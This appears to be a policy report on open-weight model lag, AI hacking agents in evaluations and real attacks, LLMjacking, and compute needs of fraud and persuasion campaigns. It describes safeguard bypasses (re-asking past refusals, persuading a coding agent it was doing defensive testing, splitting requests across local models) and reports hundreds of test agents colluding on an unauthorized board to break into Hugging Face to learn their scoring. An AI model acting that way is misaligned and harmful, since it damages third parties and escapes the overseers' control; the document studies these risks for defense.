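The lag changes from day to day. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, it matched a closed model that was 64 days old. By December 3 no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka points out that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind the best model in existence is probably longer.

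Epoch AI and CAISI measured the lag within weeks of each other, but one result is twice as long as the other. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident. For planning, four to eight months seems a reasonable estimate from all the measurements.

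Open-weight models are also cheaper to use than the closed models they catch up with. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task at list prices for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out five months later. List prices include each company's profit or loss, so they are only a rough guide to how much compute each model used.

### What runs on one gaming card

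The largest open-weight models are far too big for a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single top gaming card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card then cost under $2,500. At 4 bits per parameter, its 32 GB of memory easily holds a model with 30 billion parameters, the size a RAND study uses as its cutoff for low-compute models.

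A more recent comparison gives a similar result. Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, which would take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. It scores about 145 on Epoch's index, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed ten months earlier. The score is uncertain by several points, and Alibaba may well run the hosted version at higher precision than a gaming card allows.

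In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman forecasts that a gaming card will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on short hacking tasks. If Epoch's estimated lag of 6 to 12 months between frontier models and gaming cards still held, a model of that level would fit on a gaming card by February 2027 at the latest. Osman calls his late 2027 date conservative, but there is good reason to expect agent capabilities to take longer to reach gaming cards than benchmark scores do.

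### Whether benchmarks flatter small models

Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to optimize small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. One software developer's experience supports this. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) describes running Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters at a small company. The professional graphics card, which has more memory than a gaming card, paid for itself in two or three months. But Ellis can't trust the models to work unsupervised, because they get stuck in endless loops and make things up. Both problems are worst when quantization has shrunk the model to fit a consumer card.

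Small differences in reliability matter much more on long tasks. Suppose one model gets 99.5 percent of steps right and another gets 98 percent, and that any mistake ruins the attempt. The first model succeeds on 95 percent of 10-step tasks and the second on 82 percent. On 200-step tasks, the first succeeds 37 percent of the time and the second less than 2 percent. Real agents can correct some mistakes, so the true gap is smaller, but a benchmark of short questions will hardly show it.

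AISI's tests fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks but nearly seven months behind on a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The security company Irregular leans toward the second explanation for an earlier Moonshot model, which appears to lag less in basic security knowledge than in reliability over long periods (*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, 2026).

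Distillation could also leave gaps in what a small model can do, since the model learns only what the collected answers cover. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Kimi K3 significantly below the latest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason.

The evidence is mixed. Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag is based on METR's data on task length, and it is no longer than the lag on ordinary benchmarks. The largest open-weight models have also become much more useful in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement around it in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks people pay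 Anthropic for. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so its tests probably underestimate them slightly.

There is much less evidence about how models that fit on a gaming graphics card perform on long tasks, and a lag of 6 to 12 months is best treated as a minimum. An unreliable agent can still be dangerous if its user loses little when it fails and can keep trying.

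### Whether the lag leaves time to prepare

AISI calls the lag preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model that finds the same ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched it on three of AISI's simulated networks, was available for download in November, so defenders had five months to prepare.

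That is long enough for a software company to fix a flaw it knows about, but often too short for all its users to install the fix. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits from fixes that had not yet reached users. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, argues that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware crew can.

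October 2026 was an early test. After a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that more people and money were going into repairs, and expected vulnerabilities to keep rising for a long time before leveling off. Lambert interpreted news reports of strained security responders as "the system working." The system was working, but defenders were still busy with repairs when the next open-weight model arrived.

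Several things can shorten the useful part of the interval. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer may not notice a dangerous capability before release, in which case nobody starts preparing. Many hospitals and small utilities lack access to the best closed models, or the staff to act on what the models find. No one can extend the interval after a release, because users who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by asking again a few times.

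Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated. Delangue's argument is strongest for organizations such as Hugging Face that have skilled staff, but they were already the best able to use the preparation time.

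### An absolute level or a lead

The performance effect is reassuring only where being ahead provides protection, as it often does in a direct contest. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where a slight speed advantage can decide who profits. Something similar probably holds for two intelligence services trying to outwit each other. A country that keeps its lead in such a contest loses little when its rival reaches the level it had a year earlier.

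Biology may be different. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. If a certain level of capability is enough to design a weapon, the danger begins when someone malicious reaches that level, even if the leading developers are far ahead by then.

Some tasks also have a ceiling beyond which a better model adds little. By the early 2000s, software could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy, so the leaders had almost nothing left to gain while everyone else caught up. Harmful tasks can have a ceiling too. Once a model can reliably write convincing fraudulent emails, having a better model gives little extra protection against them. The leaders can still run far more copies of their models for defense, which may help where detection is possible.

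Computer security depends on both the gap between closed and open models and the absolute ability of open models. A company that scans its own code each month with the best closed model benefits from being ahead. A hospital with unpatched software is exposed to anyone above a fixed level of skill. AISI concluded in December 2026 that the gap had broadly held while open models had become better at hacking. Little had changed for the company, but the hospital now had to worry about anyone who could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and rent the chips to run it.

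## Agents in cyberattacks: what they achieved and what they cost

Hacking is the clearest test of whether cheap agent runs matter for security, because one successful break-in can do serious damage, all the work is digital, and an agent usually learns at once whether a step worked. In 2026 tests, agents took over simulated company networks for a few hundred dollars. Criminals have also used agents against real organizations. But the most successful agents in the tests run on some of the largest models ever trained, and nobody was defending the simulated networks.

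### The April 2026 test network

AISI tests models' hacking ability with short exercises and with cyber ranges. In an exercise, the model has to find and exploit a single weakness. A range is a simulated network of many computers, where the model has to complete dozens of such steps in sequence.

GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of "The Last Ones", a 32-step range with about 20 computers in four separate parts. Experts planted the weaknesses and arranged them in a chain. The model starts with access to the network and tries to take full control of it, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

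The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, was the first to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview. In July, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, could also finish the test.

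| Model | Weights | Takeovers in 10 attempts | Tokens per takeover, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 3 | 333 million |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3 | 333 million |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Closed | 6 | 167 million |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 0 | – |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1 | 1 billion |

The last column shows the token allowance for all ten attempts divided by the number of takeovers. The true figures are probably lower, because a successful attempt can stop early.

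These attempts cost little. At list prices, AISI paid about $85 for a 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of those four models completed the takeover. A model with Opus 4.6's price and Kimi K3's success rate would cost about $850 per successful takeover. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the same job, which would cost $2,400 at Ord's rate of $120 an hour.

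A second range, "Cooling Tower", includes the kind of computers that control industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure doesn't show how well it could attack the industrial ones. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI points out that a developer can change a model's abilities this much without releasing a new model.

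AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize the models for actions that would normally set off an alarm, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

### What a larger budget buys

Hacking agents improve with more inference compute, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured by how much. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests by AISI and Irregular that compared models from before November 2025 with models released that month. AISI gave models 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular gave them 1,000 turns, both far more than evaluators normally allow. Software condensed the record of the work as it grew so that the agents could keep going.

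AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. In its illustrative example, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million, a gain of a little over five percentage points per doubling. Newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones had leveled off.

Twenty-five short attempts may not replace one long attempt, even if they use the same 50 million tokens in total. If each short attempt had an independent 5 percent chance, at least one would succeed 72 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the long attempt. But the 5 percent is an average over many tasks, and a model may solve a few of them quickly on most attempts and never solve the rest in a short run. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.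 For a task like that, the agent needs enough tokens for one long attempt.

With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to $20 for most hard ones, and approached $100 for a few. As the budget grows, the cost per success first falls, because very short attempts rarely succeed. It then rises, because the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or has no way to solve the problem.

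More compute still improves hacking ability, but nearly anyone can get useful amounts of it. In The Last Ones, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and expected further gains beyond that. This may be partly specific to hacking, since AISI mentions METR results suggesting that gains may not continue at high token budgets for all software engineering tasks.

Larger token budgets also make progress harder to measure. AISI measures a time horizon for hacking much as METR does for software, but at an 80 percent success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. All of these estimates limit models to only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit partly because, without it, the newest models succeed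 too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

### Zero Energy

The obvious criticism of The Last Ones is that its designers deliberately included a route to compromise. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) introduces AISI's next major test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which nobody deliberately left such a route. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

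The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately administered parts, for general business, management and research, with protections such as dedicated workstations for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic security software on the machines. AISI told the agents to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no further help.

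GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier, succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the other. GPT-6 Astra's median time was 42.6 hours and its median cost was $429, so the newer model reduced both by about three-fifths. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt.

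The agents also behaved in ways AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-6 Astra's size. If the model has 400 billion active parameters, the median run used about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, which would take one H100 41 hours at 40 percent of its top speed. At that rate, the more than 100,000 chips that spent months training Astra could have done the same work in a second and a half.

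GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that a bigger inference budget doesn't easily replace a better model. The result also fits Pilz and colleagues' expectation that large developers will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first. Training compute may not fully explain the improvement, since OpenAI also changed its methods between the models. But nobody has done anything comparable on a small training budget.

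### How far the tests carry over to real networks

Zero Energy was harder to attack than The Last Ones but still easier than a well-run company. Its automatic security software was running, but no person or AI was there to respond to alarms. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' stronger protections because it didn't work well inside the simulation. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, a stage AISI had meant to include.

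The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or accumulated old software. Zorz treats this as a reason for caution about the result, but an agent could do either worse or better in a larger, untidier network. It may get lost, or it may get in through old software and careless users, as many attackers do. AISI notes that better scaffolding, larger budgets or a human guiding the agent could improve these results.

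The lack of defenders in these tests matters most, because agents may be good at breaking in but bad at staying hidden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent both on network attack exercises and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94 and 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51, even though it beat Zero Energy in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Irregular also saw no successful attack against a fully hardened target.

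Earlier evidence supports this. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that in March 2026 the NCSC judged that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that agents could sometimes get past the defenses on individual machines but left warning signals when they did. The agents also missed parts of the network they could have attacked, struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in, and varied a lot from one run to the next. Both findings predate GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded 12 times out of 12, so the finding about reliability now looks dated, while the one about noise has held up better.

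An attack's noise helps defenders only if someone is monitoring the network. A bank with round-the-clock security staff might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack, but a small utility whose only administrator goes home at five might not. The fastest run, if it began then, would have ended before midnight. An attacker with many targets can also accept being caught by most of them.

AISI ran both Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still gets through in those tests, and attackers can keep trying. OpenAI also monitors high-risk accounts across several conversations. *Sovereign by necessity?*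 describes a campaign in which the operators got a commercial coding agent to help them by convincing it that it was doing defensive security testing.

### What real attackers have done

Attackers don't publish what they spend or how often they succeed, so evidence from real attacks is less exact than evidence from tests. Most of the public evidence comes from Google, whose Threat Intelligence Group tracks hackers and helps companies after break-ins. Google also sells AI security products, and its paper *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) advertises the company's defenses alongside the findings. Google's descriptions of particular cases deserve more weight than phrases like "machine speed".

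Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first case Google knew of in which an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A criminal group planned to use it against many organizations at once. The exploit would have bypassed the second login check in a popular administration tool, but the group would still have needed valid passwords. Google found the exploit first and told the maker, which may have prevented the campaign. Google had high confidence that a model had helped write the code because it looked like a textbook example, with long explanations and an invented severity score.

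Some state-linked hacking groups used AI models to assist their work. APT45, which security researchers associate with North Korea, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. A suspected Chinese group used publicly available agent tools against a Japanese technology company. Neither activity needs much computing power, and Google thinks APT45 could not practically have managed such a large collection of exploits without AI.

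By the summer, agents were doing more of the work. CyberInsider's report on Google's September 2026 findings describes a financially motivated attacker who used a group of cooperating agents to build and launch a large credential theft operation in less than six hours. Bulk password theft is an old crime, but preparing such an operation used to take skilled people much longer. An attacker who can rebuild an operation this quickly loses less when defenders shut one down.

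In August, attackers used language models in a campaign against users of PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. The models tested known vulnerabilities and compiled lists of targets, and the attackers then hit hundreds of organizations, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026). We would expect attackers to use known flaws if agents mainly make ordinary attacks cheaper. Organizations that are slow to install fixes are most at risk, and few of them will have protections as strict as Zero Energy's.

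The closest real-world counterpart to AISI's tests is a tool called exploit_agent, which Google described in November 2026. It monitors popular web applications, identifies vulnerabilities from newly published security fixes, writes exploits for them and can launch attacks without a person's approval. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age that this was the first attacker Google had identified who automated everything from discovering the vulnerability to gaining unauthorized access. The targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in Russian on one server suggest a Russian-speaking developer or operator, although such comments are easy to fake.

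exploit_agent can use several models at once, some through commercial providers and some running on the attacker's own machines. That is awkward for anyone trying to stop it. A provider can see and refuse only the requests it receives, and if it closes the account, the operator can give more of the work to the local models. Google's account leaves open which models did which jobs, so it doesn't show that local models could manage alone. It's also unclear how many break-ins succeeded. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* calls it the first fully automated cyberattack, but the public evidence is stronger on what the tool was built to do than on how much damage it did.

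The Android malware PROMPTSPY shows that an attack may need only a simple model. It sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest models, and the model's answer determines where the malware taps or swipes. Google also found that the malware could record a victim's unlock pattern and replay it later. But PROMPTSPY relied on a model on Google's servers, and Google disabled the attacker's accounts and other assets. The attacker could have avoided that dependence on Google by running an equally simple model on a machine they controlled.

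### Stealing the compute

Attackers who need more inference compute than they can pay for can steal it by using someone else's account, keys or cloud servers to run AI models at the owner's expense. Security companies call this LLMjacking.

SecurityBrief US describes a case from Google's September findings in which an intruder entered a company's cloud account with a credential that had been left exposed online. The intruder switched on the provider's AI services, set up tools for reaching the models, and rented computing capacity in the company's name, then asked the provider for a larger GPU quota to keep unauthorized AI work running. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers also target proprietary AI models to steal credentials and take over victims' cloud environments.

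Some attackers use free trials to get compute without paying for it. Google found a professional market in anonymous access to premium models, in which suppliers register accounts automatically, use up the free trials and switch to other accounts when a provider closes one. This lets attackers get around usage limits, while the companies offering the trials unwillingly subsidize the attacks.

LLMjacking weakens some of the protection that compute costs might offer. A run that costs $168 is already cheap for a criminal, and using someone else's key makes it free. LLMjacking also makes usage records less informative. If a government asked cloud companies which customers were running large numbers of agents, a hijacked account would appear under the victim's name. But LLMjacking leaves traces that a privately owned chip does not. The victim gets a bill, and the cloud provider can see the request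 for more hardware and refuse it. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind several of the campaigns it found, shutting them down.

The intruder's request for a larger allowance is also evidence that compute still limits some attackers, such as those who want to run hundreds of agents or resell access.

### Hundreds of agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. No outside attacker was involved. METR, which investigated independently and published its findings in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved.

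Seven hundred agents is a large number for an intrusion, but a data center can run many more than that. If each had cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the whole attack would have cost about $118,000, less than the rewrite of Bun. The actual figure could be far from this, because the agents used other models and did other work. Still, a few hundred misbehaving agents use a very small share of the total compute of a developer that serves millions of people, so OpenAI could not have expected to notice them from its chip usage alone and would have had to monitor what they did.

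### Small models against large ones

The strongest open-weight results in hacking come from large models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Park, 2026, *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*). Even at 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes and needs the memory of 18 H100s or 44 top gaming cards. A criminal group can rent this hardware or buy access from a company that hosts the model.

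UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench to see how far it trailed the best closed models. ExploitBench is a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. The model is told about a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, with credit for getting partway. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. At the highest level of severity, the attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 reached that level on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the best closed models reached it on 20 on average. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

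A nearly finished exploit may crash a browser, but it doesn't give the attacker control, so partial credit makes the weaker model look more capable than it is. The gap on the last step can close quickly, though. By November, GLM-5.3 had built working Firefox exploits.

Among cheaper models, price is a poor guide to ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro's attempt at The Last Ones cost about a seventieth as much as Opus 4.5's, but it did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before DeepSeek V4 Pro and was not among the best models at hacking even then. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 attempt, but this would help only if some of those runs succeeded.

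Better scaffolds may narrow these gaps more cheaply than better models do. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested whether 18 models could break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an inexpensive scaffold then closed the gap. This fits the suspicion that weaker models stall because they lose track of a long plan, since software can keep track of a plan for a model but can't easily supply an insight the model is unable to produce. If the result holds elsewhere, tests that use a simple scaffold underestimate what someone could do with an older or smaller model.

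There is much less evidence about models small enough to fit on a gaming graphics card, and it depends on what counts as finding a flaw. A small model may well recognize a flaw when someone shows it the right few lines of code. Searching a whole program is harder, mainly because of false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of which contain a serious flaw, and a small model notices 80 percent of the real flaws but also flags 2 percent of the sound functions. It will report four real flaws and about 200 false ones. A better model that finds the same four flaws but wrongly flags only one sound function in a thousand would report about ten false ones. Checking the small model's list would therefore take about 15 times as much work.

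Automatic testing can do some of that checking, and so can a larger model. A user could have a cheap model read everything and pay for a frontier model to check only the most promising reports. The mixture of local and commercial models in exploit_agent would allow this, whether or not its operator used it that way. A small model can then be useful to an attacker without matching a large one, as long as it reduces the number of questions that the large model's provider sees.

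Small models can handle the simple parts of an attack, but the results so far don't support the claim that they have caught up with frontier models at hacking.

### Defenders with the same agents

Defensive agents are cheap for the same reasons hacking agents are, and defenders have some advantages. A software company can give an agent its full source code, run it openly for as long as it likes, and fix a flaw once for all its customers. It can also use the best closed models without disguising its requests. Google uses an agent called Big Sleep to find vulnerabilities and another, CodeMender, to repair them automatically.

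After a defender runs the agent, customers still have to install each repair. If a tool like exploit_agent can turn a published fix into an attack within hours, an organization that installs updates once a month is exposed for most of the month. More compute does little to shorten this delay, which comes from people, maintenance schedules and old equipment that can't be taken offline.

Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced states keep an advantage in long, sophisticated operations, while AI lowers the cost of work that smaller criminal groups might once have needed a specialist to do. That seems right for 2026. A ransomware crew needs to stay hidden only until it has locked the files, but an intelligence service that wants to stay inside a ministry's network for a year has to avoid detection the whole time, and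 GPT-6 Astra had barely improved at that.

After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organizations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). For a large company, that may mean using its own agents to monitor for intruders, which would provide the active defense that Zero Energy lacked. A hospital with two IT staff would probably gain more from installing fixes within days and keeping backups that an intruder can't reach.

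## Fraud, influence and biology: harm possible with little compute

Fraud and propaganda need a less capable model than hacking does. A model that loses track of a 32-step attack can still write a convincing email, and most scams and influence campaigns consist of many short pieces of text, sound or imagery. In biology, many of the specialized models researchers use take little compute to train and run. In all these fields, someone still has to use the model's output to cause harm, which can be harder than getting the output.

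### What four campaigns would take to run

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), from the American policy research organization RAND, gives the most detailed estimate for fraud and influence. It estimates the hardware someone would need to repeat known campaigns with open models of fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Puri first measured how quickly small models were improving, using more than 5,000 open models' average scores on six benchmarks from a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each date, Puri took all the models that had passed a given score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a score of 35 percent, that size shrank about tenfold in a year.

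The year in question ended well before the paper came out in January 2026. Hugging Face user burtenshaw announced the leaderboard's retirement in March 2025, so the scores can't be much newer than that. The leaderboard's best model scored 52 percent, so 35 percent is fairly modest. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

Puri then took four kinds of campaign from past cases and worked out what a model would have to produce for each.

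| Case | What the model produces | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud against the company Ubiquiti in 2015, which lost over $46 million | 2,500 to 25,000 emails of 100 to 500 tokens | 15 to 30 days |
| A network of 13,000 fake accounts that posted about Brexit | 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens | 15 to 30 days |
| Blackmail with fake nude images, as made by the DeepNude app | 75,000 to 150,000 images | 50 to 100 days |
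| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | A spoken reply to 2 to 10 seconds of speech | 1 to 2 seconds |

To measure the cost of each piece, Puri ran open models on a V100, an NVIDIA data center chip from 2017, with software that counts operations and memory traffic. The models included Mistral 7B for text, Stable Diffusion for images and OpenAI's Whisper for transcribing speech. Adding up the pieces and dividing by the time available gives the speed a campaign needs:

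required speed = operations for all text, images and sound ÷ time available

A simulation repeated this calculation many times with random values from the ranges in the table and language models of 2 to 30 billion parameters. Puri kept the middle 95 percent of the results, then multiplied the upper limit by ten to cover work the simulation leaves out, such as researching a victim, and divided the lower limit by ten to cover more efficient software.

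A single V100 or a single Apple M2 Ultra desktop chip would be enough for much of the resulting range. Ten V100s would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign. Puri writes that such a cluster would cost only thousands of dollars on eBay, and that US export controls cover neither chip.

The rule of two operations per parameter gives a similar compute estimate for the fake accounts. At the top of the range, generating 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each with a 30-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 25 minutes on an H100. That is one and a half times the compute of the hypothetical agent's 17-minute run.

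The phone fraud needs far less computation, but needs it immediately. To produce 30 tokens in two seconds, the hardware has to read all 60 GB of a 30-billion-parameter model 30 times. That is 900 GB a second, about the fastest a V100 can read from its memory. A scammer could avoid this limit by using a smaller model or 4-bit parameters.

An agent that researched each victim before writing would use more compute than Puri allowed for. Suppose it processed 225,000 tokens per employee, the average for GPT-6.1 Sol's tasks in *The World Won't Wait*. For 1,000 employees and a 30-billion-parameter model, that takes 1.35 × 10^19 FLOP, 18 times as much as writing all the emails at the top of the range. One H100 could still do it in about nine hours.

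### Ordinary work uses as much compute

The accounts' 6 × 10^17 FLOP is less than one hundred-millionth of the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US executive order. Puri argues that lowering such thresholds would hurt legitimate users first. Puri profiled five ordinary workloads and reports that each needs more compute than any of the campaigns.

The paper's own figures support a weaker claim. The table compares these figures with the total for the fake accounts, calculated from Puri's ranges using the two-operations rule.

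| Work | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-seat call center | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening a day's email for 1,000 employees | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| **Writing the fake accounts' posts** | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |
| Recognizing objects for a self-driving car for four hours | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training a recommendation system once | 10^18 to 10^19 |

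Only the recommendation system is clearly above the range for the accounts, and two workloads are below it. The email figure looks like an arithmetic error. A thousand employees who each get 100 emails of 100 tokens receive 10 million tokens, but the paper's figure is 800,000. With the correct total, email screening would need about 10^16 FLOP, which is the bottom of the range for the accounts.

Puri's conclusion about policy doesn't need the stronger claim, only that harmful and beneficial uses overlap in how much compute they need. Any compute limit strict enough to stop someone from writing 100,000 fake posts would also stop a laboratory from predicting 559 protein structures.

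### From content to harm

Puri assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns, but admits that this is not fully proven. There is good evidence for images and sound. In studies Puri cites, people recognized fake faces and synthetic voices only about 60 percent of the time, and the models that made them were far smaller than 30 billion parameters. For text, the assumption is safer now than it was for the models on the old leaderboard, because models that fit on a gaming card have improved a lot since early 2025.

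A bigger limitation is that the simulations cover only the production of content. In the email case, Puri assumes that the attacker already controls company email accounts, which someone would first have to break into. The Brexit campaign needed 13,000 accounts that the platform had not yet removed. Puri describes the campaign as "thought to have influenced" the referendum, but a count of posts doesn't show how many people read them or changed their minds.

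This gap matters less for fraud than for influence. Email reaches people whether or not they want it, most failures cost the sender almost nothing, and the sender knows a fraud has worked when money arrives. Even if only one message in 25,000 had led to Ubiquiti's loss, the campaign would still have been very profitable. The FBI counted $2.9 billion in losses from this type of fraud in 2023, though its figure doesn't separate out the cases that involved AI.

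An influence campaign has to change many minds, and it can't easily tell whether it has.

### Persuasion with small models

A model's persuasiveness depends only weakly on its training compute. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in political conversations with nearly 77,000 British adults, measuring how far each person's agreement with a statement moved on a 100-point scale. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, more than a hundredfold increase in compute would add on that trend.

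The same researchers made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The model has 8 billion parameters and took roughly a fiftieth of GPT-4o's estimated training compute. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9. At each turn, it wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the person's opinion.

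The second model was a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system was not small. The experiment shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can write persuasive replies if a much larger model chooses among them. It does not show whether a model that fits on a gaming graphics card would choose equally well.

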